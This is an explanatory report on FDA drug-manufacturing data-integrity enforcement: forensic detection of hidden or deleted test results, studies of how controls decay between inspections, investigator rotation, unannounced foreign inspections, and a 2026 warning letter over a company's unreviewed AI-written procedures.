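Samples 3, 4 and 8 are missing, sample 5 appears twice, and sample 7 belongs to a different lot. A 71-minute gap follows sample 2. Most injections are about four minutes apart, so samples 3 and 4 would account for only about eight minutes of it. An inspector should ask what the instrument was doing for the other hour. It may have been idle, or somebody may have run a dozen injections and removed them.

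This method is good at finding trial injections and abandoned runs, and it still finds them. FDA recently cited a company called Shimoga for unreported sample injections in purity and strength tests, according to RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, informed consent failure*. But the method only works if the list of signals is complete. An analyst can defeat it by using an instrument that saves nothing, or one the inspector does not know about. PIC/S therefore expects companies to keep an inventory of their computerised systems that inspectors can compare with the equipment on the benches. PIC/S also tells inspectors to check whether users can turn off automatic saving.

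Tracing takes a lot of time. Britain's MHRA wrote in 2015 guidance, which Singer and Avellanet quote, that it did not expect companies to routinely check data forensically. That seems sensible for a laboratory that blocks deletion and reviews its audit trails, but such a laboratory still needs an occasional trace to check whether those controls work.

### An invented example: eight missing injections

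If an instrument's log shows 62 injections in one day and the laboratory's reports account for 54, the inspector has to explain the other eight and starts by sorting them.

| Injections | What the electronic files show | What other records show |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Solvent with no drug in it, at 07:30 | The written procedure requires two solvent injections every morning |
| 1 | A pressure alarm stopped it at 07:55 | The logbook has a new pump seal at 08:30, and the storeroom issued one that morning |
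| 3 | Someone named them "TEST" and ran them between 09:20 and 10:00 | The notebook does not mention them |
| 2 | Tablets from batch B, at 16:40; the user then stopped the run | Nobody recorded a reason |

The solvent and the pump failure account for three injections. The inspector then asks the laboratory to calculate results for the "TEST" injections. The peaks come out at the right time for the drug and have areas of 941, 943 and 942 units. That day's standard gave 1,000, so if the samples were prepared in the usual way, the strengths are 94.1, 94.3 and 94.2 percent, all below the lower limit of 95 percent. That afternoon the laboratory reported 98.6 percent for batch A of the same product.

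The analyst says "TEST" was a practice solution made from old tablets. This could be true, so the inspector looks for records the analyst does not control. The balance printed two weights for ground tablets, at 08:50 and 12:10, but the notebook has only the later one. The sample register shows that 40 tablets arrived from batch A. The reported test used 20, so 20 should remain, but the container is empty.

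Somebody probably tested batch A in the morning, saw it fail and started again with the other 20 tablets. The inspector still cannot conclude that the batch was weak, because the analyst may have made a mistake in that test. If the company had investigated that day, it could have checked the solutions, which are now gone. It can still test the reserve sample, but it cannot explain the unreported failing result.

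The two injections from batch B are 97.9 and 98.2 percent, which both pass. Nobody hid a failure there, but the laboratory still has to explain why someone stopped the run. The inspector next searches the whole year for runs named "TEST". If they appear on 70 different days, the problem extends beyond one analyst on one Tuesday.

Even if the reports had accounted for all 62 injections, the inspector would still have had to ask whether there had been any others. PIC/S expects systems to produce a list of logins with the length of each session. An inspector would have reason to ask about a two-hour session at the instrument with no recorded injections.

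### Comparing records that different people keep

The balance records and the sample register were useful because the analyst had not written them to support the test report. The guards' gate log at Ranbaxy's Batamandi unit exposed false signatures for the same reason. To keep a false account consistent, someone has to alter every record of the event, including those kept by people who do not know about the falsification.

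PIC/S suggests comparing the times in analytical reports with when the instruments acquired the raw data. If a report has a result at 14:00 but the instrument did not finish until 15:20, someone recorded the result before the instrument produced it. FDA has used the same approach on the production floor. At the manufacturer Apollo, data from a machine's control panel showed that workers had falsified batch records, according to Citeline's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data*. FDA inspected the company in August and blocked its imports that December.

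Small differences between recorded times are normal. A guard's watch may be seven minutes fast, and a company with factories in several countries may record times in different zones. Inspectors need to look for differences that clock errors or time zones cannot explain, such as a signature on a day when the signer was not at work.

Staff can try to defeat the comparison by changing the clock. *Data Integrity Violations at an OTC Manufacturer* reports that laboratory staff at one maker of over-the-counter drugs could change the date and time and delete files. Changing the clock can make an instrument's files agree with the notebook, but it does not change the times recorded at the gate or on a separate server. People can also rewrite the paper records before the inspector collects them, as FDA staff feared at Ranbaxy. The comparison is also of little use if one person keeps both records.

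### Recycle bins, backups and waste

On many ordinary computers, a deleted file stays in the recycle bin until someone empties it. FDA (2026) told Ava that investigators had found deleted runs in its recycle bin, including some for stability tests and system suitability. Searches have also become more technical. The agency learned how to find hidden information on company computers during its investigation of Ranbaxy, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's Improved Forensics Uncovers More Manufacturing Data Integrity Issues*.

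Backups can reveal deletions even after someone empties the recycle bin. If Tuesday night's backup contains 62 files from that day and the live system now has only 59 of them, the inspector can open the missing three from the backup. The inspector needs a readable backup to do this. When an investigator asked VUAB Pharma for original data, the quality unit replied that it could not retrieve them and that its backup discs had been unreadable since at least 2013. Singer and Avellanet, who quote this reply from FDA's letter of May 2015, suggest asking every company how often its quality unit audits the backups. PIC/S expects companies to test regularly that they can restore archived data. A company that has never tested this may have lost records without intending to hide them.

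Paper waste is worth searching too, as shown by the bags of torn results at Tentamus, some of which had handwritten notes on them (*FDA Warning Letter*). Companies have responded by getting rid of the evidence, and McDowall's list of abuses includes shredding records and taking them away by truck. He also quotes a warning letter about a quality control manager who ordered employees to stand shoulder to shoulder so that an investigator could not reach parts of the laboratory. Preventing an inspection makes all the company's drugs at that site legally adulterated, but a manager might still do it to hide something worse.

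An empty bin proves very little. Brewer ends her slides with the reminder that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

### Short runs, changed settings and results that look too good

Inspectors cannot open every file, so they look for patterns that suggest where to start. Brewer recommends starting with tests that have many failures or deviations, because those give staff the most reason to cheat. She also suggests asking whether the laboratory rewards low failure rates.

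One clue within a run is that some samples ran for less time than others. If an impurity leaves the column after 22 minutes and the analyst stops recording at 20, the chromatogram is genuine but doesn't show the impurity. Another clue is a change in integration settings between samples. McDowall quotes a figure that peak integration featured in a quarter of FDA's data integrity citations from 2005 to 2017.

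Evasion has adapted most in this area. When inspectors started to look for deleted failures, some analysts ran one or two injections "just to see" and aborted the run. When inspectors asked about aborted runs, some explained them with invented malfunctions and rigged suitability tests. McDowall concludes that falsification in dishonest companies has moved from the obvious to the subtle. An inspector who counts baselines redrawn by hand will miss a change to the processing method that applies to the whole run. To find it, the inspector needs to compare that method with the version the company validated.

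Invented results can be too uniform, because people who make up numbers tend to keep them closer together than real measurements would be. Suppose a method has a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point, as in the earlier arithmetic on retesting. Even if ten batches were identical, their honest results would have a standard deviation of 0.3 or less only about once in 4,000 sets. Real batches differ, so such close agreement is even rarer. An inspector who finds it should ask for the raw files, but it isn't proof of fraud, because screening 4,000 honest sets would produce about one false alarm.

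A complete lack of failures can be suspicious too. FDA's *Analysts on Inspection* (2019), a manual for the agency's laboratory scientists, tells inspectors to ask for every initial positive result in sterility tests. If a company that fills sterile products has never had one, its testing may be at fault. Technicians occasionally contaminate a test by accident, so even a factory whose products are all sterile should get some positives. If technicians contaminated one test in 500, the chance of getting no positives in 1,500 tests would be about 5 percent.

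PIC/S describes two more signs. One is the same data set appearing more than once. Generic drug makers reused data on a large scale before the Able case. In a scandal that broke in 1989, they copied test results for brand-name drugs and presented them as results for their own, according to Singer and Avellanet. The other sign is a supplier whose material often barely meets the specification, which gives the supplier a motive to adjust results. PIC/S recommends that customers test the same material themselves and compare the results.

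A careful forger can add random variation to the numbers, or inject samples from a good batch under a bad batch's name. The second method produces real data with natural scatter, so no statistical test on those data will expose it. The sample register might expose it if the good batch has fewer tablets left than it should.

### Asking people to show and tell

FDA's laboratory manual advises inspectors to have procedures explained by "the person who actually works in this area and not management". Managers often describe the written procedure, while the person at the bench is more likely to describe what happens. The manual also tells inspectors to check that employees' workloads are feasible. For example, if a technician signed for counting colonies on 300 plates in a day and each plate takes two minutes, the counting alone would take ten hours.

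Brewer recommends asking people in different roles to log in and demonstrate what they can do. This quickly shows the inspector whether analysts can delete files even though the company's procedure forbids it. A company can remove the analysts' rights the night before, so the inspector should also ask for the history of changes to user accounts. PIC/S tells inspectors to check that the audit trail records known changes and deletions, which someone could do by altering a dummy file and looking for the entry. PIC/S also suggests letting company staff navigate the software, which avoids mistakes on an unfamiliar system but gives the staff some control over what the inspector sees.

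Interviews can reveal that recorded work was never done. A microbiologist at one factory had documented that routine samples had been collected, then admitted under questioning that nobody had taken them, according to RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal*. There was no deleted file for an inspector to recover. FDA put all the factory's drugs on an import alert in April 2026.

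Interviewing people separately helps inspectors check signed records. If two analysts have signed to say that they prepared a solution together, each should be able to say where they did it and who weighed the powder. If both were there, their accounts will agree on the main points and differ on small ones, but an analyst who was absent will have to guess.

Companies can coach their staff before an inspection. Pink Sheet reports that factories in India and China held mock inspections before FDA visits. These can legitimately help nervous employees answer clearly, but they can also teach people what not to mention. Questions about a specific file are harder to rehearse for than questions about procedures. Fear is a greater obstacle than coaching. PIC/S warns companies that punishing one employee severely may stop others from telling investigators what they know. Nervous people also sometimes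 agree with whatever an official suggests, so an inspector should look for a record that supports any admission.

### How much inspectors find without a tip

Inspectors had passed both Able and Ranbaxy before insiders exposed them. This is strong evidence that reading paper files does not find determined fraud. It is weaker evidence about forensic methods, because those inspections took place before FDA trained its inspectors to use them.

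The later record is more encouraging. FDA wrote in its 2018 guidance (also available as Part 11 Solutions' *Data Integrity and Compliance FDA Guidance*) that it had increasingly observed data integrity violations during inspections. Many of the warning letters since 2012 describe problems an inspector could have found without help, such as a shared password or a folder of trial injections. But FDA does not usually explain in the letters why it chose to inspect a site or what led its investigators to open a particular folder, so nobody outside the agency can count how many of these cases began with a tip.

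Tips can make falsified data much easier to find. Suppose that staff have falsified 0.5 percent of a laboratory's runs. An inspector who opens 40 runs at random has an 18 percent chance of including at least one falsified run, and might not recognise it. If an informant names a product for which staff have falsified 20 percent of the runs, opening just ten of that product's runs at random gives an 89 percent chance of including one. A tip also helps the agency justify a long inspection like the one at Able, which it could not repeat at every factory.

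At Able, inspectors needed the audit trail as well as the tip, because a company can dismiss an informant as a disgruntled employee, and some informants are mistaken. The audit trail supported the allegation with a list of batches that had two results each. Forensic methods are probably good at finding frequent or careless misconduct, but much less good at finding misconduct that is rare and careful unless someone tells inspectors where to look.

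Relying on informants works only if someone knows about the fraud and is willing to risk reporting it. PIC/S asks companies to provide a confidential way to report problems, including those involving senior managers. It also suggests that companies where staff find it hard to challenge their superiors should rely more on oversight and second-person review. That is sensible if the reviewers are independent, but a reviewer in such a company may find it just as hard to challenge a superior.

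### What a company has to do afterwards

An inspector who finds eight unexplained injections on one Tuesday does not know what happened on other days, so FDA makes the company find out. The news item *FDA Warning Letter calls explicitly for CAPA* (corrective and preventive action) points out that the agency often specifies the work required. FDA rejected the reply from the maker of over-the-counter drugs whose staff could change the clock. The company had admitted that its controls were inadequate but had not assessed the full extent of the problem.

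PIC/S describes what a full response should contain:

- **The extent.** The company investigates which products, batches and dates the problem affected, and justifies anything it leaves out. This stops it from examining only the instrument that the inspector happened to choose.
- **Interviews.** Someone questions current employees and, where possible, former ones. An outside expert may do this. Former staff no longer depend on the company for their wages, and some may have left because of what they saw. Under Ranbaxy's consent decree, McDowall notes, interviewing past as well as current staff was part of the data officer's job.
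- **The risk to patients.** The company assesses the drugs it has already sold and the data it has given to regulators. In the meantime it may have to recall products, test them again or warn customers.
- **The people responsible.** It reports whether they can still influence manufacturing records or drug applications.
- **Proof that the correction works.** The company monitors the new controls, and PIC/S recommends that inspectors return to see for themselves.

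FDA also adds requirements, such as the independent review of invalidated results and the yearly outside audits it demanded from Tentamus. A series of audits over several years is more likely to reveal whether old habits have returned than a single audit, which shows only that the laboratory behaved well under close attention.

The company usually chooses and pays the outside expert, so an expert who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The company can also ignore a critical expert, as Ranbaxy did. It is therefore safer if the expert's findings go to the regulator as well as to the managers.

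A thorough review is likely to turn up more violations than the inspector did. PIC/S warns regulators to expect this and advises them to keep any further action proportionate to the public health risk, so that companies continue to report violations. If each new admission brought the same penalty as the original discovery, a company would have good reason to tell its consultants to stop looking.

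## Whether controls decay on their own: studies of inspections, 2012 to 2026

A company may repair its controls after a bad inspection and let them weaken again after the inspectors leave. Individual cases cannot show how often this happens, because they involve only companies that were caught. Researchers have therefore studied the FDA's inspection records, which cover thousands of factories, including many where inspectors found little wrong.

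### Longer gaps between inspections

The main study is *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (2012), in which Anand, Gray and Siemsen followed drug factories through successive FDA inspections. They found that adherence to operating routines tended to fall over time. The decline was widespread, though much larger at some plants than at others. An inspection halted it, an effect they call renewal.

The researchers inferred decay from inspection data, without directly observing workers skipping steps. They reasoned that if plants do worse after a longer gap between inspections, staff have probably become laxer in the meantime. They used the logarithm of the time since the last inspection, so going from six months to a year counts as much as going from one year to two. This assumes that plants slip fastest soon after an inspection.

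Anand blames complacency. In the University of Illinois' *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, he points out that the companies did not get better at what they do every day, though people expect them to.

The timing of inspections could bias the result in either direction. FDA may more often visit the plants it worries about, so the plants with long gaps would be the better ones, and the study would understate decay. But FDA may also leave a plant alone for years and return only after a complaint. That visit is likely to go badly whatever the gap, so the study would overstate decay. At least some of the timing had nothing to do with suspicion, because the law at the time required an inspection at least every two years, as Macher, Mayo and Nickerson note in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a draft paper on 14 years of FDA drug inspections.

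An inspection result also covers much more than human checks, so a plant can get a bad result for a dirty mixer. Inspectors can also miss well-hidden fraud, as they did when Able got a good result. The study is good evidence that visible discipline declines, but much weaker evidence about checks that staff deliberately evade.

Mergers appeared to cause decay, while acquisitions appeared to halt it. Anand attributes the decay after mergers to a struggle over who is in charge and to people's worry about losing their jobs. In the acquisitions, a healthier company generally bought a weaker one and may have brought better quality systems with it. This is plausible, but a company sold at its worst moment would probably improve somewhat under any owner, because part of its trouble was temporary.

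Anand, Gray and Siemsen's *Erratum* corrects one number in the paper's first table. Their model let the effect of time differ for plants whose previous inspection had ended in "voluntary action indicated", FDA's middle grade. The erratum changes the estimate of that difference from –0.037 to 0.037. The sign determines whether, in the model, controls at those plants decay faster or slower than at plants in the comparison group, so it matters to anyone using the model to decide where to send inspectors. Everything else, including the main finding, is unchanged.

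In the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), Siemsen argues that a plant's need for an FDA inspection grows with the time since its last one, and that any merger should trigger an inspection. He also advises companies to counter decay themselves, for example with mock inspections involving senior managers. In an accompanying commentary, the economist Richard Manning finds the result unsurprising and asks what prevents decay. He notes that the data could not support comparisons beyond the United States and Europe, although drug manufacturing was growing rapidly in Asia.

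A later study supports the idea of renewal with a different measure, drug shortages. Wang, Anand and two colleagues combined about 20 years of FDA inspection data with shortage records. Plants that received the middle grade were 77.2 percent less likely to have a shortage in the following 12 months, and plants that received the worst grade were 96.4 percent less likely, according to Gies Business' *Study* (2025), a summary from the business school where Wang and Anand work. In 2016, however, GAO had found that bad inspection results went with more shortages.

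Both findings can be correct for their own data. A badly run plant tends to have both bad inspections and shortages, so a simple comparison makes the inspection look harmful. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences the inspection result and is assumed to have no other connection with shortages. The estimates depend on that assumption, and a 96 percent reduction is so large that its direction is more believable than its size.

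### When the same investigator comes back

An inspection may do less good if the investigator has visited the plant before. The evidence comes from medical devices, which have their own manufacturing rules, so the numbers may not apply to drugs. Ball, Siemsen and Shah studied 4,767 FDA inspections from 2000 to 2006 and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017).

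The researchers chose recalls as their measure because the number of violations is ambiguous. An investigator who finds fewer violations may be visiting a better plant or may have become complacent. Ball calls recalls "hard to manipulate" in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*.

The researchers estimated each plant's recall hazard, roughly its chance of a recall at any given time, after adjusting for differences such as its products and recent recalls. When an investigator was visiting a plant for the first time, the inspection result predicted later recalls well. With repeat visits by the same investigator, the difference in risk between plants with good and bad results shrank, and the result no longer predicted recalls reliably.

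The hazard itself also rose with repeat visits by the same investigator. It was 21 percent higher after the investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third, regardless of the inspection's result. The 57 percent figure is less certain because the data included only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

There are at least two innocent explanations. FDA might send the same person back to plants that are already in trouble. In the study's online appendix, the researchers found that neither recent recalls nor previous inspection results predicted repeat visits, although plants whose devices needed the strictest form of approval had more of them. Alternatively, an investigator who knows a plant might find more faults and so prompt more recalls. If so, familiarity should have the same effect whether or not a colleague has visited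 in between.

The recall hazard was about 22 percent higher each time an investigator made consecutive visits to a plant, but about 40 percent lower each time an investigator returned after somebody else had inspected it. Only 423 of the 1,570 repeat visits were returns after somebody else's inspection. Still, the difference is hard to explain if better knowledge of the plant was causing the recalls, because investigators in both groups had inspected the plant before.

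Siemsen suggests that managers and investigators get used to each other and the plant relaxes its standards. But in the appendix, investigators on repeat visits were about as likely as before to give the worst grade. If they had only been lenient with people they knew, that grade should have become rarer. If the plants had become riskier, it should have become more common, so the unchanged rate suggests that the investigators were missing more.

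INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports the researchers' estimate that never sending an investigator to the same plant twice would prevent about 100 device recalls a year, a reduction of 20 percent, for an extra $800,000 in travel. That is $8,000 per recall avoided, which is very cheap if the estimate is right, but the estimate comes from past records, not from a trial of rotation. A less disruptive rule would let investigators return to a plant, but never for two inspections in a row.

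Rotating investigators makes it harder to track a plant over time, because investigators differ. Macher and colleagues found that some were 30 percent more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction on a drug plant, and others 20 percent less likely, after allowing for differences between the plants. A plant's grade can therefore change because a different investigator inspected it. Training and experience accounted for part of the variation, so FDA could reduce it.

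Rotating investigators also requires having enough of them. GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) found that investigators had generally been leaving faster than FDA could hire them, and that many of those remaining were relatively inexperienced. The agency's main inspectorate for human and animal drugs had 210 investigators in October 2025, only 20 of them in the group dedicated to foreign inspections, according to *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, a presentation by Sweeney (2025), one of the inspectorate's deputy directors.

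### Twelve weeks' notice

Foreign drug plants could often prepare for their inspections. FDA gave them up to 12 weeks' notice, while its domestic inspections were almost always unannounced, according to GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022). Several investigators told GAO that notice made it harder to see how a plant ran from day to day. FDA gave notice because investigators needed visas, translators and access to the site, and because an expensive trip would be wasted if the right staff and records were not there.

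Advance notice changes what an inspection measures. An unannounced inspection shows how far discipline has slipped since the last visit, while the findings of one announced 12 weeks ahead also reflect how well the company can tidy up. If plants know when to expect inspectors, discipline may improve when the letter announcing the visit arrives and slip again soon after the inspectors leave.

FDA tried short-notice inspections in India from January 2014 to August 2015, giving plants one business day's warning or less. It then ended the initiative, partly because it had no adequate protocol or criteria for evaluating it. FDA kept some practices it had found useful, including keeping companies out of investigators' travel arrangements and having colleagues brief investigators before an inspection.

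The pandemic then stopped most inspections. FDA carried out three foreign drug inspections between March and October 1, 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. From July 2020, it announced its domestic inspections in advance to protect staff. By fiscal 2022, more than 80 percent of FDA's planned surveillance inspections were at plants it had never inspected or had not inspected for five years, up from 30 percent in fiscal 2020.

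If the 2012 study is right, controls will have weakened at many of those plants. Cuddy, Lu and Ridley (2023), in *FDA Global Drug Inspections*, found no corresponding fall in drug manufacturing or imports during the gap in inspections, so patients were taking drugs from plants that inspectors had stopped visiting. In fiscal 2023, FDA conducted 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections, still 36 percent fewer in total than in 2019.

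A new pilot of unannounced foreign inspections began in India in March 2022 and later expanded to China. FDA wanted to compare inspections with and without notice by their costs and by the number and type of violations they found. GAO reports in an update on its recommendations that FDA gave it an evaluation of the first phase, in India, dated April 2023. In October 2025 Sweeney said that the pilot was about 61 percent complete, that the overall evaluation was still in progress, and that the main difficulties were staffing, logistics and cost. FDA had not started a second pilot, to test independent interpreters, by July 2025 because it lacked the resources.

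In May 2025, before the results were available, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections at foreign plants. The commissioner, Martin Makary, called the old arrangement a "double standard", and the agency said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign plants had advance notice. The release, reproduced by Drugs.com as *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), covers food and other products as well as drugs. For drugs alone, the comparison went the other way in 2019, when 14 percent of domestic inspections and 9 percent of foreign ones received the worst grade, as Eglovitch (2023) reports in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, an article on the study by Cuddy and colleagues. Foreign plants may have looked better because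 they had notice or because FDA was visiting better plants abroad, and the percentages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The share of unannounced visits has since risen steeply, but the number of visits matters too. Miller and Zeta give totals for FDA's two Asian offices, from which one can work out approximate counts:

| Office and fiscal year | All inspections | Unannounced | Announced |
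|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | 139 | 65 | 74 |
| India, part of 2026 | 76 | 66 | 10 |
| China, 2025 | 192 | 36 | 156 |
| China, part of 2026 | 114 | 70 | 44 |

In India, the number of unannounced visits barely changed, but their share rose because FDA made far fewer announced ones. The number did increase in China. The 2026 figures cover only part of the year, so the totals will have grown since. An FDA official later confirmed that the agency made more unannounced inspections in the two countries in fiscal 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. Still, if surprise visits take more effort and FDA makes fewer visits overall, some plants will go longer without an inspection to renew their controls.

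Investigators who live in the country are best placed to arrive without warning, because colleagues based in the United States may need months to get visas. But the two Asian offices had only 15 positions for drug investigators in November 2021, and five were vacant. An office that small will find it hard to avoid sending the same person back to the same plant, so a policy of unannounced inspections could make that problem worse.

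Some evidence from the food industry suggests that advance notice of an inspection affects its results. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, a Finnish study, found that food plants received different grades on announced and unannounced visits. The researchers could not test the difference statistically but thought it large enough to recommend more unannounced visits.

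FDA could get a much better answer about how much surprise matters by choosing at random which plants receive notice. If it instead saves surprise visits for plants it already suspects, those visits will find more violations even if surprise makes no difference. If announced visits led to the worst grade 10 percent of the time and unannounced ones 15 percent, FDA would need nearly 700 inspections of each kind to detect the difference reliably by the usual standards for such trials. That is about four years of both offices' work at the 2025 rate. If the true figures were 10 and 20 percent, about 200 of each would be enough.

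### Why published findings cannot give a rate

The warning letters don't show what share of drug plants hide bad results, because FDA chooses which plants to inspect, investigators choose what to examine, and the agency publishes letters only about significant violations.

FDA had about 4,200 drug plants on its list in fiscal 2020 and planned 1,500 surveillance inspections. About 450 of those inspections were for plants it had never inspected or had not inspected for five years. It allocated the other 1,050 to the plants with the highest risk scores, leaving about 2,700 plants for a later year. Choosing plants this way is sensible for protecting patients, but it makes the inspection results a poor basis for estimating how common a problem is across all plants.

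Suppose there are 4,000 plants, FDA inspects 1,000, and it finds hidden results at 30. The share of all plants that hide results depends on how FDA chose them and how many cases its investigators missed:

| How FDA chose the plants | If investigators catch every case | If they catch one case in four |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3% | 12% |
| By risk, so that the chosen plants are three times as likely to hide results as the rest | 1.5% | 6% |

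The same 30 findings are consistent with a rate of 1.5 percent or 12 percent, depending on the detection rate. The true detection rate is unknown, and at Able it was zero for years.

Inspection results during the pandemic depended heavily on which plants FDA chose to inspect. Eglovitch reports that the share of inspections with the worst grade doubled between 2019 and 2021, for both domestic and foreign plants. Cuddy and colleagues attribute the increase to the choice of plants, because those FDA inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of violations as those it did not inspect. The doubling alone therefore doesn't show that quality collapsed. They ruled out advance notice as the cause, which makes sense because a warning should improve results.

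Suppose a fifth of plants have a bad history, and that 40 percent of these would get the worst grade if inspected, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. If FDA picked plants at random, 10 percent of inspections would end in the worst grade. If FDA instead picked plants so that two fifths of those inspected had a bad history, the figure would rise to 17.5 percent, even if no plant had changed.

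The locations of the companies that received letters can mislead in the same way. All the data integrity letters of 2015 went to foreign companies, but only four of that year's manufacturing letters went to American companies other than compounding pharmacies, according to the counts in Rx-360's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015 FDA* (2018). FDA was concentrating on Indian and Chinese suppliers at the time. American companies were capable of the same misconduct, as Able had shown and Ava would show later.

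FDA is still changing how it chooses which plants to inspect. Sweeney told a conference that the agency's focus on risk had kept it from making surveillance visits every two years, RAPS reported. In May 2026 FDA started a pilot of one-day screening inspections at plants that an AI system rates as low risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026). Investigators can stay longer if they find a safety issue. The pilot could shorten the gaps between visits, but if the ratings rely heavily on past inspections, a plant that has hidden its failures well will be rated low risk. One day is also very little time to find hidden failures, given that four investigators spent 29 days at Able.

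### Neglect, pressure and where inspectors look

Researchers disagree about whether these failures come from gradual neglect or from managers pushing for output. A sceptic could argue that controls may not be getting worse, and that inspectors find more problems where they look harder.

Most of the numbers people quote are weak evidence that controls decay, because rises and falls in warning letters mainly reflect FDA's activity that year. But FDA's choice of which plants to inspect cannot explain what investigators found inside them, such as altered sample weights at Able and wrong dates on Ranbaxy's stability tests.

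Neglect cannot explain those records either, because careless mistakes would also turn passes into failures, and the changes at Able turned failures into passes. Neglect better explains the broad pattern in the 2012 study, where many kinds of plants did worse over time.

Even that pattern could have another explanation. A manager who wants batches shipped and fears only the inspectors might let the quality unit do its job just after a visit, then interfere two years later, when the fear has worn off. The inspection data would show the same decline as if everyone had become complacent. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know which routines slipped. Complacency should affect any tedious step, while pressure from managers should mainly affect the steps that delay or block a sale.

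Researchers who start from inspection databases will tend to find neglect, because the databases cover thousands of ordinary visits, so they contain many minor lapses and record undetected fraud as a good result. Those who start from warning letters will tend to find dishonest managers, because the letters leave out most minor lapses and concentrate on the worst companies.

Neglect and management are connected causes. Pharma Manufacturing, a trade magazine, reports that the plants with the best records in the 2012 study had senior managers who enforced routines even under serious cost or delivery pressure, and ran their own compliance checks. It contrasts them with the managers of an unnamed company, nicknamed "E-Z Pass", who scolded quality staff for bringing bad news. Complacency may be the normal tendency everywhere, and managers may determine whether anyone corrects it. That would explain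 why plants differ so much, and why a healthier owner could stop the decline without an FDA visit.

K.C. Pharmaceuticals, which makes sterile over-the-counter drugs in Pomona, California, shows how hard it is to assign one cause to a single plant's violations. FDA sent the company a warning letter in August 2023 and held a regulatory meeting with it in January 2025. Investigators returned in January 2026 and found similar violations. FDA concluded in *Warning Letter 320-26-112* (2026) that the company's corrections had been "neither effective nor durable" and that it had not completed the commitments it made at the meeting.

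Some findings look like neglect. Staff missed scheduled stability tests or ran the wrong ones, and alarms went off at various times from 2024 to 2026 with no documented evidence of a systematic response. The 2023 letter had criticised the company's smoke studies, in which staff film smoke to check that clean air flows properly over the open containers. In some later studies, the camera was behind the operator, so nobody could see how the operator's movements affected the airflow.

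Other findings are hard to explain as forgetfulness. A company that fills sterile containers has to rehearse the process with a nutrient medium instead of the drug, to see whether microbes get in. K.C.'s rehearsals failed in June, September and November 2024, but it kept making and releasing products. It did not recall the products it had made between March and November 2024 until February 2026, days after the inspection ended. How it investigated a complaint depended on the client involved, not on how serious the complaint was. FDA also wrote that the quality unit could not fully exercise its authority, which suggests that reminding its staff to be careful would not have been enough.

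In one finding that fits neither explanation, shorter operators opened the protective barrier around the filling line to reach places that taller colleagues could reach with it closed. The company promised to retrain them, but FDA replied that the company should reconsider the line's design.

FDA also chooses which plants to inspect, and a recent warning letter gives it an obvious reason to return. A relapse found on such a visit is therefore weak evidence of how often corrections fail at other companies. Measuring that rate would require following every company that received a letter in a given year, including those FDA had no particular reason to revisit.

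K.C. has suspended production and promised to have an outside consultant oversee its quality unit for six months. If it had made the same arrangement right after the 2023 letter, the consultant would have left about four months before the first failed rehearsal.

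## AI-written records in drug plants and the rules on reviewing them, 2025 and 2026

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, used AI to write its procedures. The procedures at Able, Ranbaxy and K.C. were written by people, and other people failed to follow them. FDA inspected Purolea over three days in October 2025 and sent it a warning letter in April 2026.

### What FDA told Purolea

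The company told investigators that it used AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, to help it comply with FDA's rules. According to FDA's April 2 warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), it had used AI to create its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which are the templates for batch records. FDA blacked out what seems to be the name of the AI product, so the product may have been an ordinary chatbot rather than an agent.

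The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The company replied that it had not known the law required this, because the AI agent "never told you it was required", as FDA puts it in the letter. (Some commentators print a version of this reply in quotation marks as the company's own words, but FDA gives it only in indirect speech.)

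FDA cited an existing rule, 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. A company may use AI to help write these documents, but it must then check that they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. Purolea's failure to check was enough for a violation, so FDA didn't have to prove that any particular document contained an error, and the published letter includes no example of one.

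Purolea had stopped making drugs by then. If it starts again and uses AI for work that the manufacturing rules cover, any output or recommendation "must be reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit. The requirement covers advice as well as documents, so an employee who asks an agent whether a test is necessary would need the quality unit to clear the answer before acting on it.

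### A company with hardly any checks

Purolea had many problems besides its use of AI. The investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in the building. The company released its products without testing them for microbes, and it did not properly test its ingredients, including some at risk of containing a contaminant that has killed people elsewhere. The quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

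That last finding makes the case weak evidence about control decay. Decay requires a check that people still perform and sign, and FDA does not describe one at Purolea. The quality unit neglected batch records as well as the AI's documents, so there is no reason to think AI displaced a review that used to work. FDA could have cited the same rule if the owner had copied the procedures from a website without reading them.

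AI may still have given the company false confidence. Before AI, a person who knew nothing about drug manufacturing would have struggled to write a full set of specifications and procedures. She might have hired somebody who knew the rules, or gone ahead with no procedures at all. The letter doesn't show which would have happened here.

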